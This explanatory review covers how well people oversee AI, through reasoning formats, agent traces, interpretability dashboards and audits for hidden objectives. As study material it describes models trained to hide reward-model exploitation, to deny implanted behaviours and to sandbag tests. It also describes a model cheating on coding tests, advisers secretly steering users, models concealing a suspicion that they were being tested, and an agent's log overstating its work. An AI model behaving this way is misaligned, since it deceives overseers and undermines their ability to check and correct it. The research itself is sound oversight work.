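| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common of several solutions, with the level of agreement | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan first, then steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

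Plain steps did best on both measures. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people who used it found the faulty step only 57 percent of the time. People most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. They located most of the errors with it, but they also raised more false alarms than with any other format.

One guess is that a plan hurts because the reader has to check both the plan and its execution, and a sensible plan can make errors in the execution harder to notice. The study does show that extra structure did not help people see where to look. Participants barely agreed on which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, they scored between 0.11 and 0.37, with the two lowest scores for the template and the smaller problems.

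These rankings need confirmation before anyone redesigns a product around them. Each format received at most 50 judgements in the error test, split between sound and faulty solutions, so the difference between false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent is probably about three answers. For the factual problems, only two formats, the template and the smaller problems, had planted errors, which makes comparisons with the other four uneven. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could spot a fault in one version by comparing it with a sound one, which a real reviewer can't do. The planted errors did not include omissions, the kind that Park's workers missed most, so a format that helps people spot a wrong sum may not help them notice a missing step.

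### An agent with a randomly assigned opinion

In the cases discussed so far, the model's reasoning led to an answer that was right or wrong. Much professional work involves choices on which competent people disagree, and a model's argument can decide such a choice without containing any error. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this influence on 27 October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a programme with the help of a coding agent, and a coin flip decided which options the agent would favour.

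The analysts specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a measure. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, reports that they worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs the analysis. Their client, a fictional farming cooperative, wanted to know whether its advisory programme for farms had worked. The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend a policy. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

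| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust their levels for known differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll the programme out | Discontinue it |

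Each decision had two defensible options. For every analyst and every decision, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for, and hidden instructions told it to make the best case for that option. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned position, and none of them guessed it.

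On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On the registered measure, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued against it. The two figures agree, since 72 is the difference between choosing an option 86 percent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 percent when it doesn't.

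The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069, against the usual threshold of 0.05). They may also have been more willing to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that difference of 23 percentage points was not significant either (p = 0.11).

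The agent may still have influenced the analysts' final recommendations through the analytical decisions that led to them, such as which measure to use. A programme can raise the harvest per hectare while raising costs even faster, so the choice of measure can affect whether the programme is judged a success. In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation using only the agent's assigned positions on the analytical decisions. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and 50 people is a small sample for fitting a prediction, so the exact figure may not hold up. This kind of influence is still plausible, and a manager who carefully reviewed only the final recommendation would miss it.

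### How the analysts gave way, and what they said afterwards

Some of the agent's influence was less like persuasion than like supplying an opinion where the analyst had none. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77 percent of the decisions, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side also switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. By the registered estimate, the agent's leaning accounted for 53 percentage points of switching. People gave way to an AI much less often in the datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, though those tasks, unlike this one, had right answers.

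According to the researchers, the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option" and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. It did not deceive anyone. A reader can check every sentence of such a case and find no error, even though the argument for the other option is missing. Park's workers overlooked similar omissions.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated points the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

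None of this requires people to be dishonest. When people are asked to justify a choice, they give reasons for it rather than describe how they reached it, and someone convinced by a good argument will naturally repeat it. This creates a problem for readers of the justification. Many organisations treat a signed, reasoned recommendation as evidence that an expert thought the matter through, but here the reasons looked much the same whether or not the expert had. Turner, who writes about data analysis, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

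### How far the trial can be trusted

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and late registration protects less against this. The delay hardly threatens the main finding, since the coin flips still make the comparison fair and no reasonable choice of analysis would turn 86 percent into 50. The borderline results deserve more caution, because a small change in the analysis could move a figure across the limit.

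The study used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know a field well may hold firmer views on what to measure in it. The agent was also told to take a side, which an ordinary agent is not, but this matters less than it might because the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs without assigned positions. An ordinary agent may argue for its preferences less insistently, but it does seem to have them. They would be the same for every analyst who used it, whereas the study assigned positions at random, so its analysts were pushed in different directions.

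The trial measures deference but can't measure missed errors, because no answer was wrong. Neither a catch rate nor d′ can be calculated from it. Deferring to the agent may even have been sensible, since an analyst who accepts one of two defensible options has little to lose and so has little reason to spend ten minutes on the alternative. The same analyst might have challenged the agent if it had made a faulty calculation instead.

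Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that people reliably make this distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The 233 participants rated four options, one of them best by design, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer one by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 percent of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful. Those advisers, unlike Anthropic's agent, were trying to mislead, and the participants were not experts, but a worse conclusion was not enough to stop people from following the argument.

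In a study closer to the analysts' own work, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they used an agent for a data-science assessment that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the task. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes. Still, some users did hand in wrong work, and those who avoided doing so spent more time, much as the cost argument would predict.

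### How to test written reasoning

A good share of the errors planted in a test should be omissions, which are easy to make. The tester takes a correct recommendation, removes the one fact that would have changed it, and edits the rest so that it reads smoothly. Results for omissions should be reported separately from results for contradictions and false details, because a new layout could improve detection of one type and harm detection of another while the average stays the same.

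Judgement calls need a different test because they have no errors to plant. A company can pick a recurring choice with two acceptable options, randomly assign the agent to argue for one of them, and compare what reviewers choose. Suppose reviewers choose option A in 70 of 100 cases when the agent favours A, and in 45 of 100 when it favours B. The difference shows that the agent's position shifts reviewers' choices by 25 percentage points. Staff should know in advance that such tests take place, but not when.

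The company can then change the display and repeat the comparison. The agent could set out the best argument for each option, as the Anthropic researchers suggest, or ask for the reviewer's view before giving its own. If the 25-point difference falls to five points, reviewers are relying less on whichever side the agent takes.

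## Explanation dashboards and views of a model's internals

Heat maps, coloured words and written reasoning usually explain one output at a time. Developers and auditors often want to know more general things, such as which inputs a model relies on and where that will cause mistakes. Explanation dashboards chart this across a whole dataset. Researchers first tested them on simple models that predict a price or a yes-or-no answer from a few columns of data.

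### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use a standard dashboard to examine a model with six common problems. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so each input can have its own chart. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

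For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as might happen when someone carelessly fills in missing data. Predicted income therefore spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants remarked on anything odd. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense.

Three participants noticed that two columns held the same information about education, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one spotted that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" were duplicates. Across four such problems, participants noticed something in 11 of 44 possible cases. They did better when the question itself prompted them to doubt. Ten answered that a model of 1994 incomes might not work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the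 model. These counts are generous because any sign of confusion or suspicion earned credit. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts that showed the least influential inputs as the most influential and vice versa. They rated the model as less reasonable, so they had taken in some of the content, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and no less willing to put the model to use. About two-thirds of all respondents considered it ready. One person with scrambled charts explained the inputs with a story about a well-paid man that "makes actual sense", much as others have accepted random saliency maps. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants in the first study trusted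 the tools because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right".

### When a visible formula distracts

A simpler model might avoid these misreadings, since people can see everything it does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 online workers who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same predictions from a model, and some also saw its formula, which had either two inputs or eight.

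The two-input formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. This works for ordinary apartments but badly overprices one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers showed people such an apartment near the end and measured how far their estimates departed from the model's inflated price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on the odd apartment |
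|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US average | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The published test statistics imply that showing people the formula reduced their corrections by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, a modest but repeated harm. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but understanding the model did not protect them from its mistake. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input version's predictions.

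Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. Someone working through coefficients has less attention left for the apartment, and may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning in red moved people's estimates about as far as hiding the formula did. The formula with eight inputs also gave the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction first, and those with the short formula guessed well, which gave them a high number to start from. But the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out that step. Overload remains the most plausible explanation, but it is not established,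 because none of the experiments measured attention directly.

The visible formula did help the researchers themselves. They could see how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, so they could tell which apartment it would overprice. An auditor needs the same kind of help to find where to test a model.

### What an auditor of a language model can see

A language model has billions of coefficients, so nobody can read its weak points off a formula. An auditor can look instead at its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to an output. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few of them at a time:

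h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern. For any one token, almost every f is zero. Researchers call these patterns "features" and hope that each will match something a person can name, such as tax law or flattery.

There are usually too many features for people to label, so another language model writes the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure. The labelling model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label describing the feature. It then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

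*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts such labels into a display for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The display shows a card beside the text for each of the most influential features. Each card gives the label, the label's score, how far the feature pushed the verdict, and how often the feature appeared in the human and AI training texts. The display also highlights the tokens where each feature is active. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) includes example passages and the results of interventions, which test whether a feature affects the output.

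A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in sentences. The auditor picks a token and reads a few lines about what the model seems to represent there. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short text about an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The rebuilt activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

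These descriptions helped researchers investigate a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

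### How a plausible label can be wrong

A label summarises what a feature usually responds to, but an auditor is often looking for something unusual. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 places, of which 950 concern coffee and 50 concern coffins. The label "coffee" will score well. In a transcript about a funeral, though, the feature is probably responding to coffins each time, which makes the label wrong each time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* raises the more worrying possibility that a feature tracks abnormal behaviour but its automatic label doesn't reflect this at all. The highlighted tokens offer some protection, because an auditor can check the label against them.

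Written descriptions of activations can contain more detailed errors. Training rewards descriptions from which the activations can be accurately reconstructed, but it doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which hardly changed during training. For example, a description of activations from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The error is easy to believe because it fits the topic. The researchers advise reading for themes, which are more often right than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

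These rules were derived from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. The rules may work less well for claims about what the model suspected or intended, which can't be checked that way and are the claims for which auditors most need the rules.

The method also takes too much compute to use everywhere. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to choose where to look and can miss things. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response and looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's written output did.

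### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known trial with human auditors is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

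Four teams then searched the model without knowing its objective. According to *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, their possible approaches included probing the model's behaviour, analysing data and using a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found the objective. They also mention a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

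The first exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show how much the features contributed. Later work with AI auditors suggests that the usefulness of features depends heavily on the data used to train the sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a finding by Bricken and colleagues that AI agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful autoencoder's features may simply have led the agents to the incriminating documents.

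Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent tools trained only on generic text. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models, and it did not reliably help. With the written descriptions, the agent could find the cause even without the training data. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read a description that linked this to known reward-model biases. But the descriptions did not help it find significantly more of the model's odd habits. They also added nothing when the agent could search just the early training texts, where it quickly found the invented study by searching for "reward model".

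Very few controlled studies give these views to some human auditors and withhold them from others. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such studies depend on auditors being available, and that auditors can't search the same model again once they know the answer. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from AI investigators.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a Llama model to test auditing tools. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, ending each attempt with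 up to ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers from a version steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The two best tools needed no access to the model's internals. In both, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession.

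The sparse autoencoder did help in individual cases. One model criticised AI regulation when asked about specific laws, and the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. Features about governance and regulation had led the investigator to ask about AI policy. With several other tools, however, it succeeded 14 or 15 times.

### Good evidence that investigators do not use

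Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

When the investigator had a useful tool for making the model continue raw text, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of attempts. The same tool worked far better when a helper model ran it many times automatically.

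Other tools misled the investigator. It questioned the model about a third as often when it had summaries of test conversations, and half of those attempts pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The version of the model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it did not have.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Unlike the judge in the tool-only test, the investigator didn't know which answer to look for and had to think of it first. A developer who demonstrates a dashboard on a fault she knows about is in the judge's position,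 so the display will seem more revealing to her than to an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Models with implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to investigate, because the extra training can leave traces that stand out. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when a Gemma model explained a short program that used a function with parameters called "max" and "min", it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 answers.

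An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult a sparse autoencoder, written descriptions of activations, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the area under the curve for 1,294 of these predictions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

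| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With written descriptions | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools did affect the predictions, though. Written descriptions made Claude less likely to predict a change but no better at telling which edits mattered. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent when the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent when it did not. If a predicted change counts as a flag, Claude's sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.2 or 1.3 while its threshold (c) rose from about 0 to 0.3.

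A plausible description can mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and the model looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The model had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The descriptions instead suggested that the model was thinking of famous streamers, such as xqc. The predictor got this case right from the conversation but wrong with the descriptions. The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of a prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that mattered.

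Karvonen and colleagues also question how much such tools add when auditors use them to generate ideas. They told two older Claude models about the language-switching fault and three other cases from the work on natural language autoencoders, without giving the causes. For every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

This test is limited in a way that favours the conversation, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Views of the internals should matter more where no such experiment is practical, for instance when a model behaves well because of an unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never appeared in the model's output. The signs tended to become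 rarer when the prompts were more realistic, which is some evidence that the descriptions track something real. Karvonen and colleagues still conclude in a companion post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that claims about causes "should only be treated as suggestive evidence" when they rest on these tools. They recommend that audit reports distinguish between what a reader could learn from the transcript and what only the tool revealed.

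### How far this carries over to human auditors

People, too, probably fail to use some of the evidence they see. The data scientists in Kaur's study saw the spike at age 38 and explained it away, as the AuditBench investigator did with the programming features. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiment missed an odd apartment when they had a formula to study, much as the summaries distracted the investigator.

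The size of the gap could be quite different for human auditors, though. The investigator was a fairly small model limited to writing 25,000 tokens, while a human auditor may have weeks to learn a tool and can ask colleagues what a strange feature might mean. Unlike an AI agent, people also tire of long lists of features. The ranking of the tools might change too, since a person can't read hundreds of sampled texts as quickly as a model can.

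An organisation can test whether a view of a model's internals helps its own auditors by giving two groups the same set of models. Both groups get conversations and chat, but only one sees the internals. AuditBench did not penalise wrong guesses, so its success rates do not measure false alarms. Including some models without an implanted fault would show how often an alarming feature label leads an auditor to report a hidden motive in a sound model.

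## Records of what an agent did

A trace of an agent's steps is easier to read than a view of a model's internals, but it is far longer. An agent that repairs a program or plans a trip may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake can be in any of them. The overseer often comes back when the job is finished and has to decide how much of the trace to read.

Most traces have several layers. The agent in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, can browse the web, run code and edit files. It first writes a plan that the user can change. As it works, the display lists each action with a reason for it and keeps screenshots of the browser. The user can fold a finished group of actions into a short summary. The trace ends with a final answer and an outline of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies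 of how well people find errors using such a trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

A full list of an agent's actions includes any error it made, but people may never reach the error because there are so many correct steps to read. A summary takes seconds to read, but a line such as "collected the ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found every price or guessed one.

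### What people missed in an ordinary trace

In the first study, each participant ran three jobs at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

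In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, a participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The text of a trace is the agent's own account, so if the agent is wrong about what it did, the trace is wrong too. Screenshots don't depend on the agent's account, but they only help if someone looks at them.

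Many participants focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only if something looked odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. The error counts measure the combined performance of person and agent, so they only roughly indicate how many errors the display failed to help people catch. Some participants also changed the task halfway, and one accepted five of the six recipes.

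### Three ways to condense a trace

For the second study, the researchers made three condensed displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. The full trace stayed available beside all three displays.

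Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Minutes per answer | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best of 4) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

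People did worst with the flowchart, the display that focused most on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan reassures people much as a heat map on the right object does, but an agent can carry out a good plan badly.

However, each display used different tasks, so the comparison rests on two wrong answers per display, and the gap between the flowchart and the specification is six judgements. The specification may have had errors that were easier to spot. People also spent over two minutes longer with it and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra checking could explain the result as well as the layout could.

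The list of assumptions still looks like a good idea. Participants praised it, and two used it to find errors. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas the other two displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". Eight participants also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking. They put the full trace first, although it came last in overall preference.

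### A faster check with as many misses

The third study tested a display that combined these ideas. It listed the requirements and assumptions below the ordinary trace, and clicking on one brought up the matching lines of text and part of a screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

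The counts in this table follow from the paper's averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Seconds taken to catch an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after catching an error, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which the meta-analyses of human-AI teams also used. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The time taken to catch an error fell by 41 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, which gives a g of −0.65. The g was 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence after a missed error.

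The new display improved accuracy slightly because people raised two fewer false alarms about right answers, but it did not help them catch any more errors. When using it, they were also more confident after missing an error than after catching one. Someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look again or ask a colleague.

The green ticks probably contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. A commercial product that had a model fill in the list could easily have the same problem. People also tended to check parts with an obvious right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

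With 12 participants, all three effects are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for time, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes no change. The interval for confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and it treats the 22 misses as independent although they came from at most 12 people. A study would usually need about 140 wrong answers per display to detect a rise in the catch rate from 54 to 70 percent. Studies of this size are better at revealing how people go wrong than at ranking displays. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the differences between displays, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

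### When the tests pass

For programmers, a passing test is the equivalent of a green tick. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement that the automatic tests did not cover. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests, with a comment that pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work only after it passed the tests, which they knew covered only basic functions.

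Participants easily identified the visible failures. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent) and recognised four more but could not fix them. After 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

To explain how people could feel so sure, the paper separates three things that are often all called "oversight". Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as running extra tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

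Almost everyone did some checking. The table traces the 71 silent defects through the steps that it takes to catch one.

| What participants did | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two in other ways. Most failures came at the second step, when people had to decide what to check. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In five cases, people produced this kind of evidence but misread it.

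A company that logs its reviewers' activity would learn little from how much they click or type. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62 percent of the time without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed one, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate the two groups, but time spent did. Participants who fixed a defect took 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one, though part of that difference is the time it takes to recognise and repair a defect.

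Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful than ratings of confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they fixed. The ratings could not be used to compare people, because some people give higher marks than others. Programming skill also made a difference, with beginners fixing 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

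Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the second half they checked about as often as before but chose better checks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Either feedback or practice could explain the improvement, because every group saw its results. Their confidence hardly changed. Seeing the agent fail had at most a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

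The 39 percent rate is specific to these defects, since it ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The rate may be lower in ordinary work, because the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. On the other hand, one participant admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake, which may have lowered the rate in the study.

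The researchers suggest that displays should show what a passing test establishes and which requirements remain untested. This would help with the step where most people failed, but the researchers have not tried it.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

An overseer can also watch an agent while it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Twenty-two people dealt with eight such sites on their own and watched recordings of Operator, then OpenAI's browsing agent, on eight others. The screen showed the agent's plan in one panel and the browser in another. Letting the recording run counted as approval and skipping it as an objection.

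People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than without it for ten of the 16 designs, and less often for two. For the other four, everyone avoided it either way. Much of the improvement came from the agent. In a separate test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five are better evidence of what the human contributed.

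| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
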